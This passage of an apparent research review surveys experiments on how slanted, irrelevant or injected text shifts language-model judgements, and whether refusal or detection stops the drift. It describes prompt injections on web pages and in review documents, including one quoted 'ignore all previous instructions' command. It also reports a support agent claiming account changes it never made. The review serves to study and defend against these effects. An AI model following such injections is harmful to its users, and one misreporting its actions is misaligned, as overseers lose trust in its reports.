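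In a controlled test, the small model Llama 3.2-3B read 50 posts, five at a time, reacted to each, and then recommended an office-centred, hybrid or remote-first policy. When the posts were balanced, it recommended remote-first in all 50 runs. When 40 posts favoured the office and 10 were neutral, it recommended hybrid instead in 34 of 50 runs. Rearranging the balanced posts so that one side came last had no reliable effect.

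Gemma 4 E4B recommended hybrid in every run, regardless of what it read. Exposure did not change its choice, though it may have changed how strongly the model preferred that option.

Usman then showed seven open-weight models 45 posts slanted toward either office or remote work and gave them six decisions about remote work. He scored each decision's three options 0, 1 and 2, and compared the average recommendation after office-slanted posts with the average after remote-slanted ones. Over the six decisions, the gap in the direction of the posts ranged from 0.09 for GLM-4.7-Flash to 0.83 for OLMo 3. On individual decisions, a model could move away from the posts' side, as Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, did by 0.35 points when deciding how to judge employees' performance.

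Three versions of GPT-5.6, run in Codex, provide the strongest contrary evidence in this study. None of their 18 full-length comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same average recommendation after both slants on four of the six decisions, although it moved by 50 percentage points in the caution tasks.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Codex adds its own instructions, and Usman set its reasoning to low rather than switching it off. The decisions had three options, and a hybrid policy is an obvious compromise. The posts made familiar arguments, whereas the reports described failures that the model could treat as new information. Neither experiment varied these features separately.

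The Codex result also does not establish that the agent was immune, since each condition had only 20 runs. On the decision about employees' performance, GPT-5.6 Sol moved 0.40 points towards the posts' side (uncorrected interval 0.20 to 0.60). It had moved further, by 0.70, after only five posts. On hiring, five posts moved it by 0.45 points and 45 posts by 0.05. Adding slanted material therefore does not always increase drift, and a test with a long document can understate the drift a short one would cause.

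Usman, an independent researcher, used generated posts on a single topic, and no human judges compared their persuasiveness. It is also not obvious that a model should resist 40 arguments on one side, since it has no access to what the ranking system left out. The error here is treating the selection as representative, which an agent might avoid by looking for arguments on the other side.

### Text that has no bearing on the question

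Other experiments use text that contains no argument or evidence. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral questions. A story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. The word "Later" and a scenario followed, such as one about whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured the probability that the model would choose the action that follows a common moral rule.

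Unpleasant stories lowered this probability by over 30 points on average in Llama 3.2-3B, even in scenarios with a clearly preferable action. But every kind of story lowered it in that model, including pleasant ones. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most a little over 10 points in any of the four models. Much of the drop in Llama 3.2-3B therefore comes from putting any story before the question.

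The effects on GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model tested, were weaker. Unpleasant stories had no significant effect on its judgements of other people's conduct or, compared with no story, on its choices in ambiguous dilemmas. Pictures had little effect on the two small models that received them. The largest average drop was 1.1 points compared with no picture and 1.6 points compared with a neutral one.

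When Shaw and colleagues turned on reasoning for the clear-cut scenarios, the effects shrank but did not disappear. This may not contradict the result for Qwen3-32B. A model can reason its way to the correct answer in a clear-cut moral scenario. The choice between caution and speed had no correct answer, and reasoning may have given the model more opportunity to argue from the report.

The stories also show how hard it is to guarantee that added context is irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues rewrote them in the second person, so that "you" had smelt the foul smell. In one reasoning trace, the small model Qwen3-4B considered what a person in a bad mood was likely to do. If the model takes its task to be predicting a character's behaviour, the character's morning is relevant. The developer wanted a judgement about what is right, but the prompt could also be read as asking for a prediction.

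D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, chose texts with even less bearing on the question. They placed the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about household objects, such as tables, sinks and bottles, before statements from the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement online questionnaire that gives each respondent an economic and a social score from −10 to 10. In other runs, they used paragraphs about music styles or American presidents.

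Each model generated 2,480 free-text answers per paragraph, across ten question formats and four prompts that pressed it to take a side. Some of the irrelevant paragraphs shifted scores consistently in one direction. A few answers suggest how this could happen. After the paragraph about sinks, the model sometimes compared an economic system to a sink, or replied as though the model itself were a sink. The paragraphs about music are a less clean test, because a genre such as gospel has religious and cultural associations that could carry a political leaning.

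The main analysis used a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse. D'Avenia and Basile chose it because the ordinary version took no clear stance in about 35 per cent of answers. The result is therefore evidence about small models under pressure to give an opinion, and it may not apply to an agent that can decline or give a balanced answer.

### Long reading and discussion

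The experiments so far test a single decision, sometimes after a few dozen posts. Geng and colleagues tested much longer contexts. They asked a model a question, had it complete a long activity, and then asked the question again with the activity still in its context and no training in between. Their main measure is the percentage of answers that changed.

The largest changes came when another model argued with the one being tested. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions after a debate of up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and 72.7 per cent when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, changed 24.4 per cent in both settings. These figures reflect more than exposure, because the model took part in the argument and its opponent was trying to win.

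The reading task is closer to passive exposure. Six models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7 per cent of its stated answers, GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent, and Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent. The models also changed between 9.1 and 25.6 per cent of their actions, such as which utensils they chose to buy.

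When the models searched for material themselves and wrote a research report, their stated answers changed by 1.7 per cent for GPT-5 and by at most 10.8 per cent for any model, less than after reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the research agents keeping short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books. The models' actions changed about as often as after reading, by 8.1 to 24.7 per cent. An agent's stated view could therefore appear stable after research while its actions were less stable.

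Like the undirected distances in the previous section, these percentages include ordinary variation between runs. The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect, since stated answers shifted on balance towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts produced larger shifts than progressive ones, probably because the models started with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move the other way.

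The effect of longer reading varied by text. Geng and colleagues compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from four texts that had already produced changes. The share of changed answers generally kept rising with the two conservative texts, while changes with the two progressive texts tended to appear early or not at all.

They also tried to find out which sentences caused the changes. For ten survey topics, they identified the sentences closest in meaning to each topic and either masked them or supplied them alone. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers both when it read the texts in full and when the 200 closest sentences were masked. They conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than its specific information.

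In the other half of the test, the ten closest sentences alone changed 76.7 per cent of Grok 4's answers, and the fifty closest changed 90 per cent. A few relevant sentences were nearly enough to produce the shift, though they were not necessary for it. Filtering out a document's passages on the disputed topic may therefore leave much of its influence in place. The sample was small, however, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed far fewer answers, with no consistent pattern.

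### Longer agent runs

Jeong and colleagues tested how persuasion affected an agent's later work on an unrelated task. The agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4.1-nano, first had either a conversation that argued against its stated view on a controversial subject or a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. In both conversations, the agent was also asked to commit to the position it was given, so this test too involved more than exposure. The agent then researched a question on the web or wrote a program.

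After the persuasive conversation, the agent spent 56 per cent longer on web research than after the neutral one (96 seconds instead of 61) and visited 16.3 per cent more domains (an average of 2.42 instead of 2.08). In the programming task, it spent about half as long on the code and made larger revisions.

A third group of agents had no earlier conversation. They visited 2.47 domains and spent 21 seconds coding, close to the 2.42 domains and 25 seconds of the group exposed to persuasive arguments. The group that had a neutral conversation differed from both, with 2.08 domains and 51 seconds. On these measures, the neutral conversation may have altered the agents' behaviour more than the persuasive one did.

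The agent's web activity rose by broadly similar amounts whether or not the conversation had changed its view. Combinations of persona and argument that changed the agent's view more often also did not reliably produce larger changes in its work. The conversation therefore probably did not affect the research by changing the agent's opinion.

A change in a model's stated view was an unreliable signal. In a separate test by Jeong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano reversed its position and kept the reversal in 51.5 per cent of trials without any persuasive tactic. Appeals to authority, the most effective tactic, raised this to 69.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B reversed its position more often without a tactic (86.7 per cent) than with any of the five tested.

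In another version, Jeong and colleagues wrote a belief or disbelief in a claim directly into the prompt before the web task. Agents given the belief averaged 3.2 searches and 4.4 page visits, while those given the disbelief averaged 4.4 searches and 5.2 page visits. The belief group's narrower research resembles the paper's diabetes illustration but is the opposite of the main web result. Unrelated text in the context can therefore change how an agent works, but there is no clear rule yet for predicting the change. These figures measure activity, and an agent that visits fewer pages may still reach the same conclusion.

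The longest and least controlled setting is Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) put its population at about 2.6 million and examined whether contact made the agents more alike. They converted each post into a vector that represents its meaning. The daily average of these vectors soon became nearly constant, but individual posts remained dissimilar. The agents adapted little to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders or consensus emerged.

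This counts against the idea that agents who keep reading one another must drift into agreement. It is weaker evidence about drift in a particular decision, because Li and colleagues observed a running platform and could not compare each agent with a copy that had read nothing. Their vectors also capture subject matter better than position, so a post for a congestion charge and a post against it could have similar vectors. An agent might also be swayed while writing one reply but show no sign of it in the next, if the thread that swayed it is no longer in its context.

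## What a refusal or a detection tells you

Text that an agent refuses or flags usually stays in its context, so the agent's stance could still drift afterward. Only experiments can show whether and how often this happens, and each existing experiment covers only part of the question.

### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would record, for every run, whether the agent refused the content, whether it flagged the content, and where its stance ended up on a graded scale. It would then compare that stance with a matched baseline. A brief, non-exhaustive search found no published experiment that does all of this. The study in which Chen, Ren and colleagues found silent shifts in search agents comes close, but an answer that fails to recommend a product is not a refusal.

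Asking the agent whether a page is manipulative puts a warning in its context, so the question should come after the rating. The experiment should also include neutral pages, to check whether the agent is distinguishing manipulative pages or just flagging everything it reads.

Looking only at the runs in which the agent refused could mislead. Suppose the traffic agent averages 61 without the campaign page and 54 with it, and it disowns the page in half of the exposed runs. It averages 58 in those runs and 50 in the others, so disowning the page seems to cut the drift from 11 points to 3. But the agent may be more likely to disown the page in runs where it already favours the charge. If the runs in which it disowned the page would have averaged 64 without the page, and the others 58, then the drift was 6 points when it disowned the page and 8 points when it didn't.

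A researcher could avoid this problem by inserting the same disclaimer into the agent's earlier messages in a randomly chosen half of the exposed runs. This would show how the disclaimer affects the rating, although one the agent writes itself might have a different effect.

### Flagging a command and following it

The largest body of evidence concerns injected commands. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 32,187 injections from live web pages, added 6,488 from an earlier set, and built each page with and without its injection. They ran two separate tests of fifteen models on a sample of these pages. In one, the model classified a page as containing an injection or not. In the other, it carried out a user's task on the page, and a judge model assessed whether its answer or tool calls followed the injection.

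In 74.15 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that page in the classification job. This is a share of the injections that models followed, not of those they flagged. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 per cent of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97 per cent.

Those two models' published accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that Sonnet 5 flagged about 98 per cent of the attacked pages in this format and GPT-5.5 about 97 per cent. Yet Sonnet 5 followed injections it could flag ten times as often as GPT-5.5 did. Across the fifteen models, the same calculation gives an average detection rate of just under 80 per cent, so the models flagged the injections they followed nearly as often as they flagged injections in general. A high detection score therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will resist injections.

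Classification and the user's task were separate jobs, so the result doesn't show that a model noticed an injection during a task and obeyed it anyway. Only the classification prompt told the model to look for an attack, so the models may have missed injections during the task that they could find when asked. The judge also gave only a yes-or-no verdict, which can't show whether an injection that a model didn't follow still changed its answer. A researcher could measure that with the clean copies of the pages.

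A flag may also be weak evidence about the particular page. Sonnet 5 flagged 21 per cent of the clean pages in the same format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69 per cent. Flagging also depends on the format. Each page existed in three text formats, and of the attacks GPT-OSS 20B detected, it flagged 18.49 per cent in only one format.

Research on the internals of a small model suggests how a model can detect an attack without resisting it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service agent and sent it a mixture of attacks and ordinary questions. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could detect from the early layers whether a query contained an attack. But interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied, and their effect peaked at layer 24. So information about the attack was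 available well before the layers that determined whether the model complied. This doesn't establish that the model would have reported the attack if asked, and the experiment scored compliance only as yes or no.

### Rejecting a claim while the probabilities move

For factual questions, researchers can sometimes compare a model's answer with the probability the model assigns to it. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) ran 15-turn conversations and planted a false claim in the fifth turn. They presented the claim in five ways, ranging from a statement attributed to the model itself to an order to treat the claim as true.

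GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the false claim in 500 sessions. From the fifth turn onwards, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted it in 37.9 per cent of turns and GLM-4.5-Air in 23.2 per cent. A judge model also graded each answer from 1 (complete integrity) to 5 (inventing new justifications for the claim). GPT-5.4 Mini's written answers averaged 1.03, and only 156 of 5,500 scored above 1.

Giovanny and colleagues could not read GPT-5.4 Mini's probabilities, so they tested the GPT-5.4 base model from the same family. They used five short questions, two of the five presentations, and a much shorter conversation. The table converts their log-probabilities into the probability of the correct word.

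| Question | Without the false claim | Claim attributed to the model | Order to accept the claim | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Changes from "2" to "1" |
| Physics | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | Stays "mass" |
| History | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | Stays "Washington" |
| Chemistry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stays "H2O" |
| Geography | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Stays "Tokyo" |

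The largest fall, 0.83 in log-probability, cut the probability of the correct word by about 56%, but the answer also became wrong, so a reader would have seen the effect. The physics question is the better example of hidden drift, because the answer stayed the same while its probability fell by 19 percentage points in one condition and 36 in the other. Some of that probability may have gone to another wording of the correct answer. This was also one question put to a different model in a different conversation, so the result can't show that GPT-5.4 Mini drifted in the 500 sessions.

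Giovanny and colleagues suggest that the GPT model resists because it starts out very confident, so a false claim can lower the probability of the correct answer without changing the model's answer. If that is right, resistance on well-known facts may not carry over to the congestion charge, where a model doesn't start out with such high confidence.

Rejection was also often temporary. In 195 sessions, Gemini adopted the false claim and later returned to the correct answer at least once, and in 166 of those it then adopted the claim again. GLM adopted the claim again in 140 of 172 such sessions. An auditor who saw only the turn with the correction would have recorded a successful rejection. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4-series models, examined a similar instability across wordings. Heverin altered each injection prompt 25 times and concluded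 that refusal depends on the details of the prompt, so testing one version of an attack overstates a model's safety.

*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), which tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers, provides weak evidence of drift after rejection. A planted sentence saying that a language model should recommend acceptance raised GPT-5's ratings by 0.82 on average. The rise was only 0.20 when an overt command to ignore all previous instructions came before the sentence. The paper suggests that the overt command triggered a rejection. The remaining rise could mean that GPT-5 rejected the text and still drifted slightly. The same average could equally result if GPT-5 rejected the text completely in about three quarters of cases and complied fully in the rest.

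### Doubting a source and using it anyway

Some models produce caveats about a text and then rely on it anyway. In one version of the caution tasks described earlier, Qwen3-32B reasoned before choosing, and Zheng and colleagues read 48 of its reasoning traces. All 48 used the report about other organisations to support the recommended action. In 25 of them, caveats came first, such as that cases vary or that the report gave no guidance on what to do. In a proofreading task, the model's reasoning included the caveat that the report showed a correlation, not a rule, and then cited the report's favourable example as a reason to publish after a single proofread.

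This comes closer to the decisive experiment than any other evidence here, because the same test had a matched baseline and showed large shifts. But it lacks a comparison between the runs with a qualification and those without. If the shift was just as large in both, the qualifications had no effect on it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these traces. Zheng and colleagues did not choose them at random and do not claim that the stated reasons caused the choices. The reports ended with a caveat about their limits, which the model may sometimes have been repeating. A model can also consistently call evidence weak and still give it a little weight, and the traces can't show how much weight it gave. Even a trace that never mentions the report wouldn't prove that the model's choice was independent of it, since a rationale can pass on a text's influence without restating its claim.

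Other evidence comes from simulated people who rated how much they trusted a speaker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preset Identities*, had GPT-4o play thirty residents discussing a proposed waste incinerator. Ten began as environmental advocates, ten as supporters of economic growth and ten as neutral. In some conditions, a new resident argued for one side, using either facts or emotional appeals. At the end, each agent rated its stance from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection) and its trust in the newcomer, also from 1 to 7.

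The researchers counted agents that had moved at least one point from their assigned stance and rated the newcomer 3 or lower. After emotional appeals for economic growth, these made up 17.3 per cent of agents on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2 across ten runs. In the other six conditions, the averages ranged from 0 to 7 per cent.

These rates count movement in either direction. To find the direction, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a separate set of interviews with thirty agents after the same emotional appeals. Eleven agents had moved and also distrusted the source. Eight of them had moved towards the newcomer's position and three away from it. All eight were environmental advocates whose stance went from 7 to 6 and who acknowledged an economic concern in their answers.

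The newcomer probably did not cause all of this movement. An agent that starts at 7 can only move down, so any wavering counts as movement towards the economic side. The ten supporters of economic growth, who started at 1, all moved up, away from the side the newcomer was arguing for. Agents that had no contact with the newcomer or one another still ended up an average of 0.84 points from their assigned stances, compared with 1.11 after the emotional appeals. Because agents drift from their assigned stances even without any contact, a fairer test would compare the environmental advocates' final ratings with those of advocates who never heard the newcomer.

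### Asking the agent whether it was influenced

An auditor might ask the agent whether a text changed its answer. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models. They chose questions that a model answered consistently, had a simulated user push for a different answer, and then asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer.

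When the user was wrong and the model gave in to an appeal without evidence, five of the models denied the user's influence in only 1.4 to 9.0 per cent of cases. Ministral 14B denied it in 16.4 per cent and Ministral 8B in 30.5 per cent. These figures are approximate, because three people who coded a sample of the explanations agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.472, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some models also misread "my previous message" as the request to restate their answer, and correctly replied that it had changed nothing.

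Most of the models therefore acknowledged an influence that was visible in the transcript. It contained their original answer, the user's objection and the new answer, so they could have worked out what had happened by reading it. The traffic agent has no such record, because it gives its only rating after reading the page. Even if it answered as accurately as it could, its denial would be weak evidence that the page had no effect. An admission would be only slightly better evidence of an effect, since the agent might just infer that a persuasive page must have had one.

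A model's reports about its actions are easier to check, because they can be compared with the tool log. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, Ministral 8B acted as a customer-support agent that could change a user's email address. In 20.0 per cent of conversations with verified users, it said it had made the change when it had not called the tool.

### Drift away from the rejected text

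Rejecting a text can also push a model past its baseline in the other direction. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents concerned a little-known brand, Edifier, and Paeng planted a command promoting it in one of those four. Paeng then measured how often the Edifier product reached the top two.

The command worked on GPT-4o-mini, which went from 17 to 40 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. On two larger Claude models, the command had the opposite of its intended effect.

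| Model | Four original documents | Command planted in one of the four | That document replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 8% |

The last column is the most useful for judging how the models treated the document. It comes from runs in which Paeng replaced the doctored document with a review of another manufacturer's product, so it approximates what a model would do if it disregarded the doctored document completely. By this standard, Sonnet did what one would want. Opus recommended the brand less often with the planted command (4 of 50 runs) than with the document replaced (14 of 50), a gap that chance would produce only about one time in fifty. The command seems to have led Opus to discount the other three documents too, although nobody had altered them. When Paeng added false rankings, emotional language and other persuasive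 material to the command, Opus recommended the brand in none of 50 runs.

None of the Claude models openly refused in these tests. They returned an ordinary ranking with other brands at the top, so the output gave a reader no sign of the planted command. Paeng infers from the drop that Sonnet and Opus had recognised the injection, but did not measure whether they flagged it. The same models were still open to other manipulation. When given the persuasive material without the command, Sonnet recommended the brand in 70 per cent of runs, up from 26 per cent.

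A refusal can also affect what happens later in the same conversation, since it becomes part of the context. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) opened 30 conversations in the ChatGPT web interface by uploading a watermarked photograph and asking ChatGPT to remove the watermark. After ChatGPT refused this and a request to recreate the room in the photograph, DeVilling asked for four harmless images in each conversation, such as a coffee cup on a wooden table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten conversations that began with the harmless requests, it refused none of the 40.

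It isn't clear that the language model caused the refusals. A request for a short Python program succeeded in every conversation, and the refusals showed no sign of fading over several minutes. That pattern would fit a separate safety layer in the product that blocks image generation once it has recorded a violation. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the refusal to the earlier requests, but that explanation may have been a guess. The test covered only ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, on one day in November 2025. Because the control conversations included no uploaded photograph, the experiment can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the photograph and the forbidden request. Whatever the cause, a user can fix the problem by starting a new conversation.

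### What refusal does prevent

Refusal is still useful, and it is most useful against commands, which succeed only if the agent does something it should not. In the customer-support experiment by Basta and colleagues, the agent could change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models each went through 960 conversations without valid verification and never made the change, however hard the user pushed. They still served at least 98 per cent of verified users. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, had abandoned correct answers in 96 to 100 per cent of conversations under pressure in the other experiment, so a model that gives up correct answers can still refuse forbidden actions. The task may explain the difference, because the policy gave the agent a clear rule and a reliable way to apply it.

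Agents in the browser tests also look more resistant when an attack counts as successful only if it fully achieves the attacker's goal. Unrevised injections succeeded on between 0.49 and 4.00 per cent of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. For Sonnet 5 the figure was 2.05 per cent, far below the share of pages on which the judge model classed it as having followed an injection. But when Chen, Zhang and colleagues let an attacker revise each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, the success rate rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent.

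Some of the drift described above may also be reasonable. A person who finds a hidden command in a product review might sensibly trust the review less. If the manufacturer planted the command, some suspicion of its other claims is reasonable too. In Paeng's experiment, however, the command was in a blog post, which a competitor could have written to damage the brand. Opus had no way to determine who was responsible, so marking down the whole brand penalized a company that might have been innocent.

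An agent can also be justified in moving towards a source it distrusts. In the incinerator simulation, one environmental advocate called the newcomer's economic concerns valid but criticised the confrontational tone and the lack of a balanced proposal. That position is coherent, and the advocate's one-point move would count as contamination only if somebody had decided beforehand that the newcomer's arguments should carry no weight.

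### What an auditor may infer

An auditor who has only a transcript can establish that the agent wrote a refusal or a flag and, from the tool log, that it did not carry out an injected command. The table shows what the auditor can infer from each combination with baseline runs as well.

| Refused? | Detected? | If the stance drifts | If no drift appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The refusal did not keep the stance at its baseline. Movement towards the text suggests persuasion, and movement away suggests overcorrection or a deliberate penalty. | The result is consistent with a refusal that worked, but the text may have had no pull to begin with. |
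| Yes | No | The agent kept the text out of its stated reasons, but the text still affected the judgement. | The agent kept to its rule for this text. Whether it would recognise a manipulative one is unknown. |
| No | Yes | The agent saw a problem and the text still had an effect. This is an error only if the text should have carried no weight. | The agent may have discounted the text without announcing it, or the text may have been unpersuasive. |
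| No | No | Only the baseline reveals the effect. The agent might still flag the text if somebody asked. | The text had no measurable effect on these questions. A more persuasive text might. |

"No drift appears" means only that any drift was too small for the test to detect, and a test with more questions can detect smaller drift. The right-hand column also can't show that a refusal kept the stance steady. To show that, the auditor would have to compare exposed runs with and without a refusal, preferably assigned at random. When the agent refuses in only some runs, the average drift over all exposed runs is the figure to report first, because the people who rely on the agent will get both kinds of run.

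## Why an instruction to ignore a text does not remove it

When the official tells the traffic agent to disregard the campaign page, the page stays in the context, and the model computes its rating from both the page and the instruction. Whether the page still influences the rating depends largely on attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its context.

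### How attention weighs a text

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. For every token, a head computes three further vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the query q of the current token i with the key k of each visible token j, which gives a score:

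s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The head's output is the sum of the value vectors v, each multiplied by its weight:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, so every visible token has a positive weight. The ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), which analyses how distracting passages disrupt retrieval from long contexts, therefore uses the margin between the scores of a relevant passage and a distracting one to describe how they compete.

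Unlike an instruction, a mask gives a token no weight, because it adds minus infinity to the token's score and exp(−∞) is 0. *LLM2IR* (2026), a study of text retrieval, describes the mask that language models already use to hide later tokens from earlier ones.

Suppose a single head is at work where the agent is about to write its rating. A span's mass is the sum of exp(s) over its tokens. The campaign page has a mass of 1 and everything else has a mass of 9, so the page's weight is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Each value is a single number, which is higher the more it favours the congestion charge. The page's value is −1, and everything else, including any instruction, averages 0.5.

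| Situation | Mass of the page | Mass of everything else | Weight of the page | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page is in the context | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| An instruction with a mass of 1 joins it, and the page's scores stay the same | 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| The instruction also lowers the page's scores by 3 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| A mask hides the page | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

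The second row shows only dilution, and a sentence about the weather with the same mass and value would have the same effect. The instruction's meaning matters to this head only if it changes the scores or the values. Training can produce this behaviour, because the queries and keys in later layers depend on what the tokens took in in earlier layers. Lowering the page's scores by 3 divides its mass by about 20. Lowering them more would shrink the mass further, but no finite reduction brings it to zero.

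The weight of 0.005 in the toy example shows only that the page may still influence the rating. Later layers may cancel the page's contribution, or the contribution may be too small to change which number the model writes. Computers also round extremely small weights to zero. The architecture does not rule out ignoring a text completely. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves that an idealised layer can ignore positions that hold a special marker, by making the exponential of their scores 0. But the proof constructs a layer for that purpose, and nothing guarantees that training will produce an equally complete response to the words "disregard the campaign page".

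Attention weight is an unreliable measure of a text's influence. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model gave more attention to irrelevant additions in arithmetic problems when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. But the paper acknowledges that a model may also attend to a distraction in order to identify and discard it.

### A text can act through other tokens

Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model used in many of the experiments below, has 32 layers and about 1,000 attention heads. One head may give the page almost no weight while another gives it a lot. The page can also change the vectors of the tokens that follow it, including those in the disclaimer and the four other sources. It can then influence the agent's rating indirectly, through those tokens.

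*Back to the Question* (2026) measured this indirect route in a model that takes both images and text. Irrelevant images had led the model to answer some questions wrongly. In the middle layers, blocking attention from the text tokens to those images corrected 47 per cent of these answers, blocking it only from the token that produces the answer corrected 3 per cent, and blocking every connection to the images corrected 56 per cent. If web pages act in a similar way, hiding the campaign page only from the final step would leave much of its influence in place.

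The order of the texts matters too. Because the mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones, an instruction that comes after the page cannot change the page's keys and values. It can only change what later tokens take from them. An instruction that comes before the page can change both, although this doesn't establish that it works better in practice.

### Words in the context become more likely

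A text seems able to influence a model even without making an argument. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that five language models gave a higher probability to words that had already appeared in the prompt, even when the added context was one random word. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer.

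The probability of such words typically started between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Even after a hundredfold rise, a word that started at 0.001 per cent would rarely appear in an answer. The size of the rise also depended on meaning, with false statements, such as that Japan is in Africa, raising the probability of their key word more than true ones did.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences and to opinions, using 26 models. For factual questions, they compared each model's answer without context with its answer after one of three added texts. The table gives the average accuracy of six models, the basic and instruction-tuned versions of three small ones. (Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.)

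| Text before "Which country is Tokyo in?" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.1% |
| A true statement about another city | 55.9% |
| A false statement about Tokyo | 46.5% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 69.8% |

In the last row, most of the average fall in accuracy came from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which lost 27.6 percentage points after reading its own answers. Accuracy rose slightly in four of the six models.

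Liu and Chu tested opinions with 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Before answering a question, such as how important family is, the model read an answer to a different question, such as why somebody would not want immigrants as neighbours. When the model's original answer was supportive, it stayed supportive in 82.1 per cent of cases after the model read a supportive answer and in 73.4 per cent after it read an opposing one. When its original answer was opposing, it stayed opposing in 63.6 per cent of cases after the model read an opposing answer.

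Those texts matched the model's answer only in whether they were for or against something. A stricter test gave the model its own original answer. Supportive answers stayed supportive in 94.4 per cent of cases and opposing ones stayed opposing in 79.1 per cent, so even text that agreed with the model sometimes changed its answer. A second run without any context would show how much of this change is ordinary variation. If the effect is real, an auditor cannot treat a page as harmless merely because it supports what the agent would have concluded without it.

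Larger models were less likely to repeat the exact sentence in the context. But an opinion in the context also made a prepared statement on the opposite side of the issue more likely, and this effect grew with model size. A page against the congestion charge might therefore make a model more likely to produce arguments on both sides, because those arguments share a subject and a style.

Liu and Chu trained a procedure to find which attention heads make a model favour the context sentence over its own answer. The procedure switches heads off until the model no longer does so. In the six models, the context had raised the sentence's average log-probability per token by 2.02, roughly a 7.5-fold increase in probability. Switching off the 2 to 4 per cent of heads that mattered for at least half of the relations tested cut the increase to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads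 left it at 2.01.

Accuracy recovered less. On the questions in this test, it fell from 77.5 per cent without context to 60.7 per cent with it, and disabling the heads raised it only to 64.5 per cent. The instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models recovered most of their losses, but the base Gemma model, which had fallen from 61.5 to 7.8 per cent, hardly recovered. In at least some models, therefore, repeating words from the context accounts for only part of the lost accuracy.

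Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, show that switching off attention heads doesn't necessarily restore the original preference either. They placed a true but irrelevant statement, such as one naming Tokyo as Japan's capital, before a request for China's capital, then measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer to the distracting one. Where the statement had weakened this preference, switching off 80 heads raised it by an average of 1.46 times the amount lost, making it stronger than it had been without the statement. They also caution that finding heads whose removal helps does not fully explain how the model chooses between the two answers.

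### Where an irrelevant number takes effect

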